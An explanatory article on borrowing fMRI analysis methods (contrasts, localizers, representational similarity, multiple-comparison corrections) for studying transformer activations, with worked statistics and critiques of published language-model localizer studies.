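# fMRI-style analysis of transformer activations: contrasts, regions of interest and representational similarity

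## What fMRI measures and what a transformer records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in a person's brain while they read, listen or solve a problem. Neuroscientists have developed standard ways to analyze these measurements over more than three decades. Since about 2018, and far more often since 2024, researchers have applied the same analyses to transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. A typical study gives a model two kinds of text, finds the parts of the network that respond more strongly to one kind, and then tests what those parts contribute. Other studies compare how a model and a brain represent the same set of sentences.

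For both fMRI and transformers, the analysis starts from a table of numbers, with stimuli along one side and measured locations along the other. This shared format is why the methods transfer so easily. But the numbers themselves have little in common, which causes much of the trouble with the borrowed methods.

### The signal in a brain scan

Deoxygenated blood is weakly magnetic. It disturbs the scanner's magnetic field and makes the signal from the surrounding tissue fade faster. Seiji Ogawa and colleagues first demonstrated this effect in animals in 1990, according to the review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, oxygenated blood flows in, the share of deoxygenated blood falls, and the patch looks brighter in the scan. Researchers call this the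 blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

The fMRI signal is slow. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery* describes a very small dip for a second or two, then a rise that peaks four to five seconds after the stimulus, then about ten seconds of recovery. The signal is also coarse. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026) had 52 people read in the scanner at one word every 400 milliseconds. The scanner took one image every two seconds, or every five words. Each voxel, the small block of tissue measured as a unit, was about 2.1 by 2.1 by 4 millimeters. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* reports 16,000 to 24,000 neurons for a voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimeters. At that density, one voxel in the reading experiment pools signals from roughly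 a quarter of a million neurons.

To get a response to one condition out of this slow mixture, Gao and colleagues did what most fMRI researchers do. They wrote down when each condition was on and off, smeared that on-off curve with the standard shape of the blood response, and fitted the result to each voxel's time course:

y(t) = β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + nuisance terms + noise

Here y(t) is the voxel's signal over time, x₁ and x₂ are the smeared curves for two conditions (for example, sentences and nonwords), and the nuisance terms account for head movement and slow drift. The fitted weights β₁ and β₂ are the voxel's responses to the two conditions. Each voxel is fitted separately, a procedure that *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* describes as the gold standard of the field.

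It is harder to establish what kind of neural activity drives the BOLD signal. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, drew on monkey experiments that combined electrodes with scanning, and on similar work with other techniques. In some cases, neurons had stopped firing entirely but the blood response was undiminished. Logothetis concluded that BOLD reflects a region's input and internal processing more than its output, and that it can fail to distinguish excitation from inhibition. He also concluded that the size of the signal does not accurately reflect differences between regions, or between tasks within one region. This last limit is a problem for the many fMRI studies that compare two tasks within a region. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) reports that the signal can even move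 in the opposite direction to the oxygen use it is supposed to track.

### The activations of a transformer

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still often use for detailed study, has 12 blocks and uses vectors of 768 numbers.

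Each block has two parts. The attention heads move information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something from the noun that "it" stands for. The feed-forward layer then works on each token alone: it expands the vector into a longer list of feed-forward neurons (3,072 of them in GPT-2 small), applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the original length. Neither part overwrites the vector. As Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, explain, most such models add each component's input to its output, so that what any component receives is the sum of everything earlier components produced. Leaving out a rescaling step, one block does this to a token's vector h:

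h′ = h + attention(h, earlier tokens)

h″ = h′ + feed-forward(h′)

The running sum is called the residual stream. Activations are the intermediate numbers the transformer computes, and the counterpart of a voxel is a unit, which is one coordinate of an activation vector at a given layer. Recording the residual stream after every block of GPT-2 small gives 12 × 768 = 9,216 units, each with a value at every token.

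This record is complete and repeatable. Running the same sentence twice gives the same numbers, apart from tiny rounding differences. A chatbot's replies vary because of a random draw among possible next tokens, which happens after the model has computed its activations. Unlike fMRI, the record doesn't blur neighboring words together, so the researcher has to choose how to summarize a sentence, for instance by taking the vector at its last token or averaging the vectors for all its tokens.

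### Three analyses and their questions

A contrast subtracts each voxel's or unit's response to a control condition from its response to a target condition. The result shows where in the system the response differs between the two conditions.

A region of interest (ROI) is a set of voxels or units that researchers choose in advance. They usually choose it with a localizer, a short standard experiment whose contrast finds those selective for one function. They then measure only that set under new conditions to learn what the region does.

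Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the whole patterns of activity that different stimuli evoke and tabulates the distance between every pair. The table shows how similarly the system represents the stimuli, and a researcher can compare a brain's table with a model's without matching voxels to units.

### The human networks behind the localizers

Most of the localizers adapted for language models come from work on three sets of human brain areas. The best known is the language network, which Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, place in the frontal and temporal lobes, on the left side in most people. It responds to spoken, written and signed language, and when people speak or type. Damage to these areas in adulthood causes aphasia, a loss of the ability to understand or produce language. The usual localizer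 takes a few minutes and compares responses to sentences, such as "nobody could have predicted the earthquake", with responses to strings of nonwords, such as "u bizby acworrily mape las pome". The nonwords look and sound roughly like language but have no meaning or sentence structure, so subtracting the response to them should remove the response to letters and sounds alone.

The multiple demand network, in the frontal and parietal lobes, responds to many kinds of mentally demanding tasks. To find it, Gao and colleagues had people remember locations that flashed in a 3-by-4 grid, four in the easy version and eight in the hard one. The theory of mind network responds when people reason about what someone else believes or wants. One of its main areas is where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The network's standard localizer compares stories about a person's false belief with stories about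 an outdated photograph or map, which is also inaccurate but isn't anyone's belief.

Neuroscientists run these localizers in each participant because people differ in where the areas are. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* found that 4 of 10 people had language regions in a part of prefrontal cortex that group averages assign to a different network. Gao and colleagues tested six versions of the language localizer, pairing reading with tasks that ranged from pressing a button to judging the sentiment of a question and its answer. Within each person, sentences minus nonwords picked out the same voxels in all six versions. But when participants had a real task to do, the multiple demand network also responded, to both sentences and nonwords.

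Some neuroscientists reject the language network on these terms. In *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) call the localizer circular because it defines the network by its response to language, and researchers then test the same regions for language selectivity. They also think that averaging over tens of thousands of voxels exaggerates the selectivity. In *The language network is topographically diverse and driven by rapid syntactic inferences*, Murphy and Woolnough (2024) object to relying so heavily on fMRI selectivity and to treating the network as uniform. Hanna and colleagues count Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, among those who doubt whether one can separate the form of language from its use at all.

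The charge of circularity seems too strong. A localizer guarantees that the chosen voxels respond more to sentences than to nonwords, but not that they stay quiet during arithmetic or music, which the selectivity tests check. Stanford University's *Brain scans reveal language-specific brain networks* (2026) describes a study by Cory Shain and Evelina Fedorenko that weakens the charge further. They took 1,957 scanning sessions from 1,199 people and grouped brain regions by whether their activity rose and fell together, without using any information about the task. One of the resulting networks responded strongly to language and little else. When they excluded all the data from language tasks, they still found a very similar network in each person.

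That answers the worry that the localizer creates the network. It does not show that language is processed only there, which is the larger disagreement. A region is also selective only relative to the conditions tested. In *The Extended Language Network*, for example, a language-responsive region counts as selective if it also responds more to language than to one hard working-memory task. The same disagreement applies when someone runs the sentences-minus-nonwords contrast on a transformer with the same stimuli and calls the result its language network.

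### Why interpretability researchers borrowed the tools

Much of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, has proceeded from the bottom up by tracing how small circuits produce a behavior. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that the field also needs other levels of analysis, with which neuroscientists have decades of experience. The paper uses three levels of explanation from the neuroscientist David Marr, with a cash register as the example. At the level of computation, the register adds. At the level of algorithm, it might work on decimal digits from the right and carry when a column overflows. At the level of implementation, it consists of gears or silicon. The paper places localizers and lesion studies at the level of implementation and representational similarity at the level of algorithm. It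 describes the search for specialized regions in artificial networks as being at an early stage.

Neuroscientists have identified prefrontal areas that are active when people deceive, but they still debate whether those areas have any causal part in deception. Similarly, a researcher who used only a localizer on a language model could find activations associated with deception but couldn't tell whether they help cause it.

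A transformer, however, lets the researcher test causation. In humans, as Hanna and colleagues point out, causal evidence has to come from brain damage or coarse magnetic stimulation, and finer methods work only in animals. Anyone with a model's weights can silence a single unit, run the text again, and then restore the unit. Mahowald and colleagues proposed that language models might reason better if they separated language from thought as the brain does, and researchers can use localizers to look directly for such a separation in existing models.

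He and colleagues gave a reason to expect that functions are harder to tie to particular parts of a model than to particular parts of a brain. If biological learning adjusts connections using mostly local information, it may produce more modular structure than training an artificial network does.

### What corresponds to what

In the table below, an exact match means that both kinds of study use the same thing. A loose match means that two things play the same role in the analysis but differ in ways that can change the conclusion.

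| In an fMRI study | In a transformer study | Match | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written stimuli | The same text | Exact | None in the words themselves |
| Table of distances between stimuli | The same kind of table | Exact | None in the format or the arithmetic |
| Voxel | Unit | Loose | A voxel pools many thousands of neurons; a unit is a single number |
| Participant | Model | Loose | Participants are a sample of a population; studies often cover a few models with similar designs and training text |
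| Scan noise | Variation over stimuli | Loose | A repeated scan gives new numbers; a repeated run of the model does not |
| Brain damage | Ablation (replacing the activations of chosen units) | Loose | Damage spills across functional borders; ablation is precise and reversible but can put the model in a state it never normally enters |
| Delay of the blood response | None | Absent | Each activation belongs to a known token and layer |
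| Position in the cortex | None | Absent | A unit's index says nothing about which other units resemble it |

*Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* describes an attempt to make network units more comparable to voxels. The researchers treated AlexNet, an image-recognition network, as a brain in a scanner and simulated each voxel as a weighted average of nearby units. They could do this because AlexNet's convolutional layers keep a map of the image, so their units have neighbors. The residual stream of a language model has no such map. Coordinate 211 is no closer to coordinate 212 than to coordinate 700, so there is no obvious way to decide which units to pool, and researchers usually score them one at a time. A single unit may still mix features as much as a voxel does. Transformers appear to store more features than they have units, which researchers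 call superposition, so one unit takes part in several features, much as many biological neurons respond to a mixture of things.

Statistical tests also support different conclusions in fMRI and transformer studies. Gao and colleagues scanned 58 people and excluded six, including three for moving their heads too much and two for drowsiness, problems that don't arise with a model. They treated the remaining participants as a sample and tested whether an effect would hold in other people. A significance test over 200 sentences in one model is evidence about whether the effect would hold for other sentences of the same kind in that model. Researchers would need to test more models to learn whether it would hold in a different model, or in the same one retrained from a different random start.

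## Contrasts: scoring each unit by its response to two conditions

To run a contrast on a transformer, a researcher gives it the target and control texts one at a time, records every unit's activation at each token, and reduces these values to one number per unit for each text. The researcher then ranks all the units by a statistic that measures how much each unit's numbers differ between the target and control texts.

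In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) ran the sentences and nonwords of the human language localizer through 18 models and took the top-ranked units as each model's language network. In a Llama model with 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers, this meant scoring 131,072 units. Several later studies follow the same approach.

### Four contrasts

**Sentences minus nonwords** carries over most directly. The human stimuli are already text, and each is 12 words or 12 nonwords long.

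**Hard minus easy arithmetic** needed some changes from the human version, in which a hard sum comes to more than 20 (18 + 5) and an easy one to less than 10 (4 + 2). AlKhamissi and colleagues used additions and subtractions of numbers between 100 and 200 for the hard problems, and of numbers between 1 and 20 for the easy ones. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) instead compares multi-step arithmetic with questions about short narratives that need little calculation. Unlike the original, which varies only difficulty, this contrast also varies the subject matter, so a unit that merely responds to numbers would score well.

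**False belief minus false photograph** uses the ten stories of each kind from the human localizer. For *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) wanted many more, so they had GPT-5 write 100 new stimuli for each condition in four sets of materials. In one set, the target and control share a story. For example, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, a glitch records the offer as 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The target question is about what Ben believes, and the control question is about how much money he will now have. Nobody has yet tested the new stimuli on people in a scanner.

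The **grammatical minus ungrammatical** contrast is more of an adaptation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) uses BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) applies the same contrast to bilingual models. A model has to process the structure of both sentences in a pair, so the contrast does not compare grammar with no grammar. Responses that are equal for both sentences cancel out, which leaves the units that respond to the violation or to its absence.

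In the table below, the settings for the grammar contrast come from Kryvosheieva and colleagues and the rest from AlKhamissi and colleagues.

| Contrast | Stimuli per condition | Value used for each stimulus | How the study matched token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences − nonwords | 240 | Last token | Cut every stimulus to at most 12 tokens |
| Hard − easy arithmetic | 100 | Mean over tokens | No matching described |
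| False belief − false photograph | 10 | Mean over tokens | No matching described |
| Grammatical − ungrammatical | 1,000 per phenomenon | Last token | Used nearly identical sentences |

### Reducing many tokens to one value

In the models in this table, a token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. But that vector also depends heavily on the last token itself and on which word is likely to come next. The mean over all tokens is less sensitive to any one of them, but it includes tokens that came before the relevant part of the text.

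Averaging activations over a whole sentence can dilute a contrast, as with the pair "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump" from *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026). The first two words are the same in both sentences, so the activations at those words are identical, and including them in the mean shrinks any difference that appears from the third word on.

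Li and Kim avoided this where they could. For 40 of the 67 BLiMP phenomena, annotations mark the word at which the ungrammatical sentence goes wrong. They recorded the model's activations at that word, at the token just before it, and at the final punctuation mark. They then tried to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using the difference between the average activation vectors for the two groups. The token before the error serves as a control because nothing has gone wrong yet. At that token, accuracy stayed between 2.62 points below and 1.65 points above the accuracy with shuffled labels.

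### The t-statistic and the size of the difference

Neuroscientists call the equation they fit to each voxel the general linear model. The contrast is the difference between its two condition weights, β₁ − β₂. Some researchers use this difference directly, as in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), which measures a voxel's language selectivity as its weight for sentences minus its weight for nonwords. To test whether the difference is reliable, researchers divide it by its standard error:

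t = (β₁ − β₂) / SE(β₁ − β₂)

The standard error depends on how much of the voxel's signal the fitted curves leave unexplained.

A transformer has no slow blood response to model, so researchers can compare the two lists of values directly. Most use Welch's t-test, which Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, write out in full. With T for target and C for control:

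t = (mean_T − mean_C) / √(s_T²/n_T + s_C²/n_C)

Here s is the standard deviation of the unit's values across stimuli and n is the number of stimuli.

An ordinary two-sample t-test is a general linear model with one row per stimulus and one column per condition, and Welch's version drops the assumption that both conditions have equal variance. When the conditions have the same number of stimuli, as in all four contrasts above, Welch's t equals the ordinary t and only the p-value can differ, so the choice between them doesn't affect the ranking. The important difference from fMRI is that the denominator of t includes scanner noise for a voxel, but only variation between texts for a unit.

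Suppose a unit averages 0.60 over 240 sentences and 0.45 over 240 nonword strings, with a standard deviation of 0.50 in both conditions. Then:

t = 0.15 / √(0.25/240 + 0.25/240) ≈ 3.3

The effect size, d, is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, or 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30. When both conditions have n stimuli and the same standard deviation, t = d√(n/2). With 2,400 stimuli per condition, t rises to about 10.4 and d is still 0.30.

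The unit is only weakly selective, despite its t of 10.4. If its values are normally distributed, a randomly chosen sentence produces a higher value than a randomly chosen nonword string about 58% of the time. A person in a scanner typically gets through 96 stimuli of each kind in a session, but a model can process thousands in minutes. A researcher can therefore add stimuli until t is as large as they like for any unit with a real difference, however small.

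In published results, a contrast can be highly significant even when the difference between conditions is small. *Topoformer* (2025), which tests a transformer with a built-in spatial layout, reports strongly significant selectivity even though average activity was very similar in the two conditions. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions*, the theory of mind contrast had a t of 25.4 but a selectivity of only 0.15 on d′, a measure similar to d. That test was run across 598 units rather than across stimuli, and the large number of units raised t.

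Small stimulus sets have the opposite problem. With ten stories per condition, the unit in the example would have a t of only 0.67. Chance would also distort the ranking much more. Among units with no real difference, measured effect sizes would typically differ from zero by about 0.45, compared with 0.09 for 240 stimuli. This is a good reason to be wary of the ten-story contrast in models, even though ten stories are enough to find the network in people.

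A paired test can help when each stimulus in one condition has a match in the other. Kryvosheieva and colleagues treated the two sentences in each BLiMP pair as unrelated, whereas Tsvilodub and colleagues used a paired test wherever their stimuli matched one to one. If a unit's values for the two members of a pair correlate at 0.9, pairing raises the t in the example from 3.3 to 10.4, as much as collecting ten times the stimuli would. The correlation varies from unit to unit, so pairing can also change the ranking of units.

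### Signed and absolute activations

AlKhamissi and colleagues describe their contrast as a difference in activation magnitude. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who follow their procedure, take the absolute value of each activation before running the t-test. This makes some sense as an analogy with the brain, where a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. But a unit in the residual stream can have a positive or negative activation, and later layers can use either sign.

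If a unit averages +1 for sentences and −1 for nonwords, again with a standard deviation of 0.50 and 240 stimuli per condition, its t on signed activations is about 44, and it separates the conditions almost perfectly. On absolute activations, it averages about 1 in both conditions, so its t is about zero.

Taking absolute values can also produce a large t for a unit whose mean response is the same in both conditions. If a unit averages zero in both, with a standard deviation of 1.0 for sentences and 0.5 for nonwords, its signed t is about zero. Its absolute values average about 0.80 for sentences and 0.40 for nonwords, which gives a t of about 9.

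In Llama-style models, flipping the sign of a unit, along with every weight that feeds into it or out of it, leaves the model's output unchanged. Whether a unit goes up or down for sentences is therefore partly an accident of training. A unit with a t of −44 distinguishes the conditions just as well as one with a t of +44, and the units that don't distinguish them have values near zero. Jamaa and colleagues nonetheless rank units by signed t and describe those with the lowest values as the least involved in the task.

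Tsvilodub and colleagues use a better method, ranking units by the absolute value of t and drawing their comparison group from the units with t closest to zero. This method keeps the +1/−1 unit and doesn't depend on an arbitrary sign.

### Pure insertion

Whichever statistic a researcher uses, what the result means depends on how the two conditions differ. Neuroscientists call this reasoning cognitive subtraction. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* explains that the two conditions should have similar inputs and similar responses, such as a button press, and differ only in the processing between input and response.

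Subtracting the control response from the target response relies on an assumption called pure insertion, which is that the target condition adds one process and leaves all the others unchanged. If the control condition evokes a response c and the target evokes c + p, subtraction leaves p, the response to the added process. But if adding the process also changes the shared processing from c to c′, subtraction leaves p + (c′ − c), and the contrast can't separate the two parts. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* gives an example from memory research. Recognizing a pair of words involves recollecting them and finding them familiar. To isolate recollection, a researcher needs a control task that relies on familiarity to the same degree.

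Neuroscientists have long criticized the assumption. According to *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies*, general linear models replaced simple subtraction because they provided valid statistics, but critics objected that these models still assume the brain combines processes linearly. *An information theory account of cognitive control* argues that researchers almost never measure how much information each condition contains, so a difference in brain activity may just reflect more information or less probable events in one condition. *Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal Imaging Evidence* points out that even a perfect subtraction shows only that a region is active during a mental process, not that activity in the region implies that process.

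Pure insertion isn't guaranteed in a transformer, even though each component adds its output to the residual stream. Each component's output is a nonlinear function of what earlier components have added, so changing an early output also changes later ones.

Researchers can test the assumption, though. AlKhamissi and colleagues also ran their models on scrambled real words and on "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep the grammar of a sentence but replace its content words with nonwords. If sentence structure adds a separate process, it should add the same amount with real words as with invented ones:

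(sentences − scrambled words) − (Jabberwocky − scrambled nonwords) = 0

AlKhamissi and colleagues used these conditions to describe units they had already selected. Researchers could use the same materials to test pure insertion in every unit of a model, which would take very little compute.

A more basic problem with the arithmetic contrast is that a transformer performs the same operations for each token whether the problem is 4 + 2 or 134 + 178. People work harder on harder sums, and their multiple demand network responds more. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that nothing in a model's training objective penalizes the number of active neurons, and that a transformer has no meaningful counterpart to the brain's metabolic costs. Some units may still respond more to hard problems, but the usual reason to expect this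 doesn't apply.

### Matched for a reader but not for a model

A control condition that is well matched for a human reader can still differ from the target condition in how many tokens it has and how common and predictable those tokens are for a model.

Sentences and nonwords differ in all three. Most common English words are a single token, but a tokenizer has to break a nonword like "acworrily" into several pieces, so twelve nonwords usually make many more tokens than twelve words. Cutting everything to 12 tokens equalizes the count, but a sentence keeps most of its words while a nonword string may lose half of its items or more. AlKhamissi and colleagues took the value from the last remaining token, which is probably a whole word near the end of a sentence but often a fragment from the middle of a nonword string. A unit that responds to whole words, or to predictable text, could therefore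 score highly without doing anything specific to language. The human localizer also has the predictability problem, but not the problem with fragments.

In the arithmetic contrast, the numbers differ in length. Some tokenizers, including Llama 2's, split numbers into single digits. Suppose a unit has a value of 1 on every digit and 0 on every other token, and the prompt has six non-digit tokens. The unit's average over all tokens is 0.50 for a problem with two three-digit numbers, 0.40 for two two-digit numbers and 0.25 for two single-digit numbers. The unit would look selective for hard arithmetic, although it only detects digits.

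False-belief and false-photograph stories differ in vocabulary as well as in the reasoning they require. Tsvilodub and colleagues suspected that such surface differences affect models more than people, which was one reason they wrote new materials. Using the same story in both conditions removes most of the problem, but the questions are still worded differently, and they recorded activations immediately after the question, at the last token before the answer.

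They also tried requiring a unit to pass several comparisons. Their belief materials include a second control, descriptions of people that require no reasoning about minds. They computed t for every pairing of a target set with a control set and scored each unit by its lowest value, so a unit with values of 9, 7, 6 and 1.2 scores 1.2. The units selected by this method and by the simple contrast overlapped by about half for the belief materials and about two-thirds for materials on communicative intent. So the choice of controls, and how a researcher combines them, greatly affects which units are selected.

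The grammar contrast has the best-matched stimuli of the four, but it confounds grammaticality with predictability, because an ungrammatical sentence is nearly always less probable than its grammatical counterpart. In one of two controls, Kryvosheieva and colleagues took only grammatical sentences, randomly labeled half of them "ungrammatical", and checked whether the method still selected the same units from two halves of the data. The overlap was 1.03%, compared with 63% to 95% for the real phenomena. This control shows that the method doesn't select the same units regardless of the labels, but it doesn't address predictability.

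In another control, the researchers replaced a noun or verb in each grammatical sentence with one of similar length and frequency, which made the sentence odd but still grammatical. The units that responded to these substitutions overlapped with the units for grammatical agreement by 13.33%. Different kinds of agreement overlapped with each other by 15% to 23%, and the researchers concluded that the agreement units mainly capture syntax. That conclusion seems too strong, because agreement units overlapped less with the units for other grammatical phenomena (6% to 8%) than with the units for odd word choices. A shared response to surprising words would explain these overlaps at least as well. The frequency matching was also loose, allowing a replacement word to be up to ten times more or less common than the original.

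Li and Kim went further in separating grammar from the properties that usually accompany it. Before comparing sentences, they subtracted the average vector for each token, so that a difference between the words "like" and "likes" would not be mistaken for a difference in grammar. They also tested whether their grammar measure picked up plausibility, factual truth and other properties that affect how acceptable a sentence seems. Across 25 models, they concluded that these properties couldn't fully explain the separation between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. But their evidence concerns whole activation vectors and doesn't show that any single unit is free of these confounds.

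Effects tend to be smaller when the two conditions are more closely matched. *Topoformer* uses both sentences matched for length and predictability and pairs that differ in only one word. Selectivity was weaker for the one-word pairs, and it was weak for the contrast between correct and incorrect agreement.

Han and colleagues took matching furthest, by using the same task in both conditions. One of their pairs is 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, which have the same length, format and difficulty but different answers. This removes most of the confounds above, but because both problems require addition, a unit that contributes equally to both cancels out. The difference instead picks up units whose activity changes with the particular numbers. To find out which of those units matter for the answer, Han and colleagues had to combine the difference with an estimate of each unit's effect on the model's output.

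## False positives, reused data and analyst choices

Even a well-matched contrast can pick out voxels or units unrelated to the function under study, because researchers test so many of them. In the best-known demonstration, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead 18-inch salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They ran a standard contrast, photographs minus rest, on 8,064 voxels. Sixteen passed a threshold of p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

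About eight of 8,064 voxels would pass that threshold by chance. Sixteen isn't surprising either, because smoothing the images makes neighboring voxels share noise, so false positives come in clumps. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels were left, even after they loosened the corrected threshold from 0.05 to 0.25.

All the major fMRI software packages offered such corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. For the full paper of the same title, Bennett and colleagues checked fMRI studies from 2008 and found that 193 of 260 in the journal *NeuroImage* had corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had.

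### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper revised in November 2026, argues that interpretability has a similar problem with deeper causes. Its counterpart to the salmon is a network with random weights, which has no learned mechanism to find. The paper lists published cases in which interpretability methods still produced plausible explanations of such networks. These methods include probes (simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations), circuit discovery (the search for a small subnetwork that reproduces a behavior), and sparse autoencoders (separate networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features).

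The paper's simplest example is BERT, a 2018 language model, with randomized weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the review's sentiment (positive or not). Some of the correlations had p < 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

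Correcting for the number of tests removes the chance correlations. The probe's success is different, because even a random network passes on information about the words it receives. "Wonderful" and "terrible" get different random vectors, and a probe can learn which vectors go with good reviews. To measure what training adds, the researchers ran the same probe on ordinary BERT and on 100 copies with fresh random weights, and calculated:

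p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks)

Every layer of trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. Only the middle layers differed significantly from the copies at identifying parts of speech.

The researchers also predicted latitude and longitude from place names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time they kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first block, and randomized only the blocks. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random blocks lowered this to about 38%. The trained blocks did not clearly outperform random ones until the final layers.

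Sparse autoencoders can also score well on interpretability measures when part of the system is random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that autoencoder features often scored about as well on automated measures when the underlying transformer was random as when it was trained. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These autoencoders had an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

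Individual units can also look selective in an untrained network. Wilam (2026, *Calibrated concept profiles*) studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a code-writing model with 147,456 feed-forward neurons. For each of 188 Python constructs, such as the "for" loop, Wilam scored every neuron by how much more the neuron responded to the construct than to the same word elsewhere, for example in a comment. Wilam scored the neurons separately on two independently generated sets of prompts and compared the top 5% from each. The two selections shared 84% of their neurons at the first trained checkpoint and 28% in the untrained network, compared with 5% expected by chance.

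Some neurons respond consistently to a Python construct before the network has learned any Python. Finding the same neurons with new stimuli therefore shows that the first result wasn't a fluke, but not that the model learned the response. To test that, a researcher also needs to run the localizer on an untrained copy of the model.

*Dead Salmons* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would compare it with the same analysis of a suitable null, report its uncertainty, and say whether they claim that activations contain some information or that the information affects the output. The null can be a fully random network, but researchers can also randomize a single block, shuffle the labels, rotate the activations at one layer, or use an early training checkpoint. Most of these take little compute, and 20 random networks are enough to reach p < 0.05, since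 the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21.

Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, a problem that the paper considers the most basic and that better statistics can't solve. In its toy example, nodes A and B each copy an input X, and the output is "A or B". With B switched off, A alone reproduces the output, and with A switched off, B does. "The mechanism is A" and "the mechanism is B" therefore both fit perfectly, and preferring the smallest mechanism doesn't decide between them. A different intervention, forcing either node to 1 while X is 0, changes the output and so shows that both nodes must be part of the mechanism.

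### 131,072 tests at once

Chance correlations are the easier problem, but the numbers involved are large. The 32-block Llama model described earlier has 131,072 units. If none of them distinguished sentences from nonwords, about 5% would still pass a threshold of p < 0.05:

0.05 × 131,072 ≈ 6,554 units

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 131,072, or about 3.8 in ten million. This keeps the chance of even one false positive, called the familywise error rate, at or below 5%. With 240 stimuli per condition, a unit needs a t of about 5.2 to pass. The example unit from the section on contrasts, with a t of 3.3, would fail. If all 131,072 units were pure noise, about 140 would have a t at least that far from zero.

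Such a strict threshold also rejects many units with real differences. Researchers who can accept some false positives usually control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. In the most common method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a researcher sorts the p-values of all m units from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

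p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q

where q is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept. The k units with the smallest p-values pass. If q is 0.05 and 10,000 units pass, the cutoff is about 0.0038, which is 10,000 times looser than Bonferroni. On average, no more than about 500 of those 10,000 units should be false positives.

False positives cluster in transformers, as they do in fMRI. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a chance difference in coordinate 211 after block 10 will probably still be there after block 11. A researcher could mistake the same difference in consecutive layers for independent confirmation. Neuroscientists can correct for clustering using the size of groups of neighboring voxels, but this method doesn't directly apply to units in the residual stream because they have no neighbors.

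These corrections don't help a researcher who selects a fixed percentage of units instead of applying a threshold. The top 1% of 131,072 units is 1,310 units, whether or not any unit is selective. If every unit were pure noise, the top 1,310 would have an average effect size (d) of about 0.24 with 240 stimuli per condition. With ten stories per condition, as in the original false-belief localizer, all 1,310 would have a d above 1.1, which is more than the 0.8 that psychologists usually call a large effect.

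### Significant but not selective

More text reduces this noise, but it also raises t for every unit with a real difference, however small. Nearly every unit will have a real difference, because sentences and nonwords differ in so many ways. With enough text, nearly every unit therefore becomes significant, even after correction. With 100,000 texts per condition, a d of 0.023 is enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold.

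*Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks* reports that brain scans showed significant signal changes in nearly all regions, including some that nobody expected to play a role in the tasks.

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for attention heads involved in moral judgment. They used pairs of phrases such as "comforting a crying child" and "mocking a crying child". For each head, they copied its output on the better phrase into the model's run on the worse one and measured how far the model's verdict moved. In a Llama model with 512 heads, 442 had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on control pairs about neutral matters such as the weather, even after correction for the number of heads.

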